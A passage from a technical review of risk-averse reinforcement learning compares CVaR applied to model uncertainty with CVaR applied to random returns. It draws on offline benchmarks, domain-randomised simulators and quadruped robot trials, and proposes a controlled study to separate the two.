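In RiverSwim and LunarLander, the ellipsoid's lead is largest with the least data and then mostly disappears. This is consistent with caution that fades as data accumulate, although scores near the ceiling leave little room for a lead. In a fourth task, deciding when to replace a machine, the ellipsoid led by 6 points on the smallest dataset and trailed by 2 on the middle one. Less caution also helped slightly on the smallest RiverSwim dataset, where an ellipsoid covering 90% of the critics scored 60 and one covering all of them scored 55.

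These experiments show that the form of epistemic caution matters, but they don't measure how much caution itself helps. Both methods in the table are pessimistic about the critics, and the study has no version that simply averages them. With 1,000 CartPole transitions, neither method matched the average score of 90 that the data-collecting policies achieved. The scores are average returns, so they leave open whether the method protects against rare bad outcomes.

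### Averaging over a hundred models

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty for uncertainty. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, maximises the posterior mean of the expected return, using 100 equally weighted networks as the posterior. It draws one network for the whole of each simulated episode. The policy takes the episode so far as input, so it can adapt as evidence accumulates about which kind of environment it is in.

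A bandit with two actions illustrates the case for removing the penalty on disagreement between networks. The dataset contains only the first action, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second action as for the first. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent always chooses the first action. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the second and then settles on the better one, so over 100 rounds it loses a little if the second action is worse and gains a lot if it is better. As in the earlier example of trying B once, the argument holds only if the agent survives the trial.

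Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to stop values from growing too large. After $H$ simulated steps, the training target for an action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^H Q,$$

where the $r_j$ are simulated rewards and $Q$ is the agent's own estimate of everything that follows. An overestimate in $Q$ feeds back into later estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, $Q$ keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY therefore simulates for as long as it can, often for hundreds of steps, and stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Epistemic uncertainty still limits where the policy trains, but it does not lower the estimated value of an action.

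When Ni and colleagues set a stricter limit, stopping each simulation once disagreement reached its 90th percentile in the dataset, the average score on 12 D4RL robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the shorter simulations brought the overestimation back.

This suggests another explanation for the divergence in the 1R2R experiments. 1R2R simulates only one or five steps, so its targets depend heavily on its own estimates. Discarding the best candidates lowers those estimates, so part of CVaR's benefit may have been to limit this feedback. Longer simulations can also limit it.

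Ni and colleagues also tested smaller ensembles. The average fell to 71.6 with 20 networks instead of 100, and to 65.9 with 5. NEUBAY has no risk aversion, so the drop must come from a poorer set of models. This supports the suspicion that the single-network version of 1R2R did worse partly because its model was worse.

NEUBAY scored close to the best conservative methods where the data cover varied behaviour, and fell behind elsewhere. On the 12 D4RL robot datasets, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for VIPO, the strongest conservative method. On a set of maze tasks, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. Across 33 datasets, it was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality data and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. The NEUBAY experiments, like those for 1R2R, used the true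 environment to choose two settings per dataset.

Adding caution back to NEUBAY helped only on particular datasets. Ni and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the networks' disagreement from each simulated reward. A small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at 79.8 or 80.4, and the largest cut it to 57.4. But on Hopper's medium dataset, which has narrow coverage, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The low score without a penalty is the kind of failure epistemic CVaR ought to prevent, and averaging over 12 datasets largely hides it. The study did not test CVaR over the 100 networks, which at $\alpha = 0.05$ would average the policy's returns in the five networks where it does worst.

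On most of these datasets, an offline agent does not need CVaR to avoid exploiting errors in its model. It can get most of the benefit by using many models, running long simulations and limiting where it trains. The result is weaker evidence about safety, because a user has one dataset and one trained policy, and scores can vary widely between training runs. For example, NEUBAY's scores on the random Hopper data had a mean of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 28.5 across six training runs.

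### A posterior that sharpens without new data

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* describes PSPO, another algorithm without an uncertainty penalty. In the main experiments, PSPO uses ten networks as dynamics models and, during training, adjusts how much weight each one gets. The weight of a model $T$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta F(T)}$, where $F(T)$ is the average squared difference between the critic's estimates and the values that follow from the model's predictions, and $\beta$ controls how strongly $F(T)$ affects the weight. A model therefore gains weight by agreeing with the critic rather than by predicting the recorded transitions well.

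The difference matters for any method whose caution comes from the posterior. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* gives an example with two equally probable models, in which the same action leads to a state worth 1 under one model and −1 under the other. With no data to distinguish them, the action is worth 0 on average. If the critic starts slightly above 0, the optimistic model fits it better and gains weight, which raises the critic's estimate further. At $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this process settles at a value of 0.94, with 98% of the weight on the optimistic model. If the critic starts slightly below 0, the result is the opposite.

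The weights on the ten models also became concentrated in the real experiments. They were equivalent to equal weights on 1.3 to 2 models for the HalfCheetah datasets and on about 7 models for the Hopper medium-expert data. Epistemic CVaR over the HalfCheetah weights would add little caution, even though the amount of data had not changed.

PSPO still scored well, averaging 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets against 88.2 for PMDB, a more pessimistic method that also keeps a belief over models. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. On the 12 datasets that NEUBAY also used, PSPO averaged 84.0, close to VIPO's 83.6. These differences are too small to show which form of caution is best.

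PSPO is also cautious, because its objective penalises the policy for moving away from the behaviour that produced the data, whatever the models predict. Removing this penalty lowered the score on every dataset, by 5% to 79%. Giving the ten models equal weights also lowered every score, by 2% to 68%. Even the full method predicted higher returns than the policy achieved, whereas predictions from a correct posterior would be right on average.

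PSPO also did well on the currency task from the 1R2R study, but that comparison measures average return, not performance in the worst tenth of episodes. Without risk aversion, 1R2R averaged 99.7 on that task but 31.4 over its worst tenth of episodes, so a high average does not show that a policy avoids bad episodes.

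## Tests in dynamics that differ from the training model

In the offline benchmarks, the same simulator produced the data and scored each policy, so the model's errors came largely from gaps in the dataset. A deployed robot may also meet a heavier load or a slippery floor that the dataset doesn't include. Researchers test for this by training a policy in one set of dynamics and scoring it in another. The results depend heavily on whether the new dynamics lie inside the range the policy trained on.

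### Training on the worst of many simulators

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, ran an early test of this kind on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They varied four physical properties during training: torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Torso mass, for example, averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5 and stayed between 3 and 9. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

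1. It draws 240 sets of parameters, each of which defines a simulator.
2. It runs the current policy for one episode in each simulator.
3. It keeps the episodes with the lowest returns, a fraction $\alpha$ of the total.
4. It updates the policy on those episodes only.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, each update uses 24 episodes. Training was unstable when it started with a small $\alpha$, because the policy learned mainly from failures and explored too little. The first 100 of the 200 updates therefore used every episode.

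Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values close to the training distribution. A return above about 2,500 means the robot hops to the end of the episode without falling.

| Training | Average return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many simulators, $\alpha = 1$ | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
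| Many simulators, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Many simulators, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many simulators, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

The policy trained in a single simulator fell in more than half of the tests. Training on many simulators without CVaR nearly doubled the average return, but the robot still fell in more than a quarter of the tests. Adding CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ more than doubled the 10th percentile of return and lowered the average by only 5%. A milder level of 0.5 did not help, and 0.05 was slightly worse than 0.1 on all three measures.

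In another test, every training simulator had a torso mass of 6, and only the other three properties varied. The policy trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. Epistemic CVaR gives no direct protection against an error that all the models share. The policy more likely tolerated other masses because a gait that handles changes in friction and inertia also stays stable with a somewhat heavier torso. The test compared this policy with one trained in a single simulator, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the variety of simulators or from the CVaR.

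### Reweighting the simulators with real data

The distribution over simulators starts as a guess, and EPOpt can correct it with data from the target system. It draws parameter sets $p_i$ from a sampling distribution $S$ and weights each one by

$$w_i \propto L(\tau \mid p_i)\,\frac{P(p_i)}{S(p_i)},$$

where $P$ is the current distribution and $L(\tau \mid p_i)$ is the probability of the observed episode $\tau$ in that simulator. It fits a new normal distribution to the weighted samples, trains the policy again, and collects another episode. As the distribution narrows, the policy becomes less cautious.

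Rajeswaran and colleagues tested adaptation on a target whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. After 5 episodes on the target, the robot could hop without falling, and after 11 it had a good policy. Learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. The sampling distribution was uniform, so it covered the true parameters even though the initial distribution gave them little weight. They warn that adaptation is less reliable when the samples come from a prior that makes the true model very unlikely.

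### Selecting bad episodes also selects bad luck

The objective in *EPOpt* is epistemic CVaR, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, and an episode can rank low either because its simulator is hard or because of chance. In practice, the algorithm therefore optimises joint CVaR.

Suppose the mean return varies across simulators with a standard deviation of 1, and returns within a simulator have a standard deviation of 10. The worst tenth of simulators, ranked by their true means, would average 1.755 below the overall mean. If the algorithm instead picks the worst tenth of single episodes, the simulators that produced them have true means averaging only 0.17 below it. Running 100 episodes in each simulator and ranking the simulators by average return would increase this gap to 1.24, but would take 100 times as many episodes.

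The mixing probably had little effect on Hopper, whose dynamics are deterministic. For the policy trained at $\alpha = 0.1$, the 10th percentile of returns within a simulator nearly equalled the mean, so differences in starting position added little variation.

### CVaR over tasks

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) applied CVaR to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy that adapts to each new task from experience. The objective has the form of epistemic CVaR, with a distribution over tasks in place of the posterior. Because the tasks themselves vary, for example from one robot to the next, this distribution does not narrow as training data accumulate. The agent's uncertainty about its current task can still shrink as it acts.

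Applying CVaR to tasks also makes training easier in principle. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, to make updates less noisy. With return CVaR, every baseline except the $\alpha$-quantile biases the update, because changing the policy changes the probability of the episodes in the worst fraction. The probability of a task doesn't depend on the policy, and Greenberg and colleagues prove that no baseline biases the update in this case. Their proof assumes that tasks are selected by their true expected returns. In their experiments, they ran each task once per update, for two episodes, so luck still affected the selection.

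The simplest version, which trains only on the worst tasks in each batch, failed to learn on any of the simulated running robots. A second version, RoML, learns which tasks are hard and draws them more often, so every episode contributes to training. On HalfCheetah, with body mass between half and twice the normal value, RoML raised the CVaR at 0.05 from 1,072 to 1,259 and left the average almost unchanged. With a different baseline algorithm, RoML raised the CVaR by 6% and lowered the average by 10%.

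RoML improved the CVaR in all 18 comparisons, although some gains were tiny, such as an increase from 1,365 to 1,368 on one Ant task, where the standard deviation across training runs was about 4. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the results show protection against hard cases within a known range. Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR, which optimises CVaR in ordinary reinforcement learning and reached only 902 on the HalfCheetah mass task. CeSoR was designed for a setting without task adaptation, so its low score is weak evidence of which kind of CVaR is better.

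RoML needs control over the training tasks. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) avoided this by collecting data from a single training environment and applying a risk measure to a distribution over transition models. They report robust performance and safety across a range of perturbed test environments.

### Return CVaR under added noise

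Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on return CVaR and tested them on three simulated robots, both without noise and with three strengths of random noise added to the forces the robots applied. They did not change mass or friction. The best CVaR level, meaning the fraction of worst returns averaged, was 0.9 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Walker2D. On BipedalWalker, all the risk-averse policies beat the risk-neutral one at every noise strength.

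The risk-averse policies also did better without added noise, so much of their advantage may come from better training. HalfCheetah and Walker2D have deterministic dynamics, and the policies here were deterministic too, so the spread of returns the critic learned probably reflected its own errors. Ignoring the highest predictions may have limited overestimation, as it may have in 1R2R.

### A four-legged robot in simulation and on hardware

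Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested a wider range of changes. They trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in simulation, maximising the average return subject to a constraint on the return's CVaR. During training, they added noise to the sensor readings and varied the joint gain between 22 and 27 and the joint damping between 0.3 and 0.7. The CVaR therefore covered both randomness and a narrow range of models.

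They compared five levels of $\alpha$ with an ordinary risk-neutral policy in eight changed simulations:

| Change at test time | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in the velocity readings | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
| Commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
| Rough ground, with height differences up to 10 cm | small $\alpha$ |
| Random pushes every 5 seconds | small $\alpha$ |
| Friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | $\alpha = 0.25$ |
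| Old sensor readings repeated 60% of the time | $\alpha = 0.25$ |
| Joint gain between 10 and 50 | risk-neutral |
| 20-degree slope | risk-neutral |

With drifting noise or delayed commands, the policy at 0.05 had nearly twice the average return and CVaR of the risk-neutral policy. The abstract claims this advantage for unseen environments in general, but the risk-neutral policy was best in two of the eight test environments. Zeng and Dixit describe those two as closest to training, which seems doubtful because they introduced a slope that training lacked and a range of gains eight times as wide.

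CVaR did not help with changes in joint gain, the only physical property that varied in both training and this test. Training on gains of 22 to 27 does little to prepare a policy for gains of 10 or 50.

Zeng and Dixit then ran three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot. It walked on flat ground, climbed a ramp and crossed turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Measure | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | Risk-neutral |
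|---|---|---|---|
| Success on flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success on the ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Success on turf | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Reward per second on the ramp | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Reward per second on turf | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

Some caution helped on both difficult surfaces, but the best amount differed between them. The most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb the ramp in 30% of attempts. The samples were small. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per entry, but most of the percentages are not possible with 15 trials, though they are with 20. Even with 20 trials, a gap as large as that between 85% and 55% would appear about 8% of the time between two equally good policies.

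To avoid choosing $\alpha$ in advance, the robot can try several policies and increasingly favour the one with the highest return. In the trials, this method settled on the risk-neutral policy on flat ground and on $\alpha = 0.25$ on the ramp, within about two minutes. On turf it ruled out $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy that stayed upright most often, because that policy earned less reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their method doesn't favour safer policies with lower rewards. The method also requires a robot that can survive the trials.

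### When caution about noise carries over

Optimizing the CVaR of returns helps when the environment changes if noise and model error lead to the same failure, because staying away from that failure protects against both. Suppose a robot walks beside an edge, random sway moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the training model omits a constant drift of 10 cm towards the edge. With the drift, a policy that aims to stay 20 cm away falls with probability 16%, while one that aims to stay 30 cm away falls with probability 2.3%.

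However, the margin depends on the noise in the training model. If the sway has a standard deviation of only 1 cm, a policy that keeps three standard deviations away stays 3 cm from the edge, and the same drift always carries it over the edge. The CVaR theorem predicts this limit.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) states a similar condition for safety costs. A risk-sensitive policy meets its safety limit in the real world if its caution reduces the cost by at least a bound on the cost of the gap between simulation and reality. The paper also argues that this reduction is never negative, but it could still be smaller than the bound.

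Caution can even hurt when the new dynamics require more forceful movement. The short steps that kept the four-legged robot stable on turf made it worse at climbing. In the experiments by Greenberg and colleagues, a simulated humanoid trained with heavy bodies learned to lean forward so that gravity helped it move. It would have no particular reason to learn this if it trained against noise in a body of normal mass.

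Recent papers still often treat return CVaR as a general defence. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the dual form of CVaR and says that optimising CVaR introduces robustness to model misspecification. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) is more careful. It notes that trusting the critic's return distribution assumes that all uncertainty is aleatoric, and it calls aversion to epistemic uncertainty vital for handling real-world shifts, though it tests its policies only in simulation.

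### A posterior learned in the wrong environment

Epistemic CVaR has its own weakness in these tests, because its caution fades as data accumulate even if the deployment environment is different.

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) tested both uses of CVaR in the coin-guessing game and an inventory problem. It applied composite risk at every step, with an inner measure for randomness and an outer one for the posterior. The agents trained for 2,000 steps with coins that landed heads 60% of the time, and the tests used heads rates from 30% to 90%. The inventory tests shifted the demand distribution instead.

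In both problems, applying CVaR at 0.6 to the posterior gave lower worst-case costs across the test environments than averaging over it. But both methods converged to the same policy in the training environment, as theory predicts when the posterior narrows. The agents were most robust early in training, and Han and colleagues suggest that stopping early might make them more robust still. An agent that stops early is cautious because its posterior is still wide, and how cautious it is has no fixed relation to how far the deployment environment differs from the training one.

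In the inventory problem with known transitions, optimizing CVaR of the random costs made the manager reorder sooner, at a stock of 5 units instead of 2, but still restock to 8 units. A method that planned for errors in the transition model instead lowered the target to 7 units, so caution about random costs did not hedge against a wrong demand distribution in the same way.

Han and colleagues also tested their method on real market data, where the agent had to hedge an option it had sold. The agent lost 401 and 190 on two options when it applied CVaR to the posterior, compared with 96 and 99 when it averaged over the posterior. Each figure comes from a single price history, so it may mostly reflect luck.

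### The missing comparison

The study by Han and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, but it reports results separately for each inner risk measure and does not compare return CVaR in one model with epistemic CVaR under a risk-neutral inner measure on the same score. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that made this comparison, in simulation or on hardware.

Such a study would train at least four policies with the same network, data and computing budget:

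- a risk-neutral policy in one fitted model;
- a return-CVaR policy in that model;
- a risk-neutral policy over an ensemble;
- an epistemic-CVaR policy over the same ensemble, with enough episodes per model to average out luck.

The two CVaR policies should be tuned to give up the same amount of average return in the unchanged environment, because the same $\alpha$ does not necessarily make them equally cautious. The tests would then vary one property of the environment within the ensemble's range, then beyond it, and vary another property that is the same in every model. Comparing the policies' expected returns in each changed environment would keep chance differences between episodes from affecting the result.

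Repeating the study with datasets of different sizes would show how quickly the epistemic policy loses its margin as the dataset grows, and whether the return-CVaR policy's margin is still useful after that. The study should also be run in both a nearly deterministic and a noisy version of the training environment, since in theory return CVaR protects much less in the nearly deterministic one.
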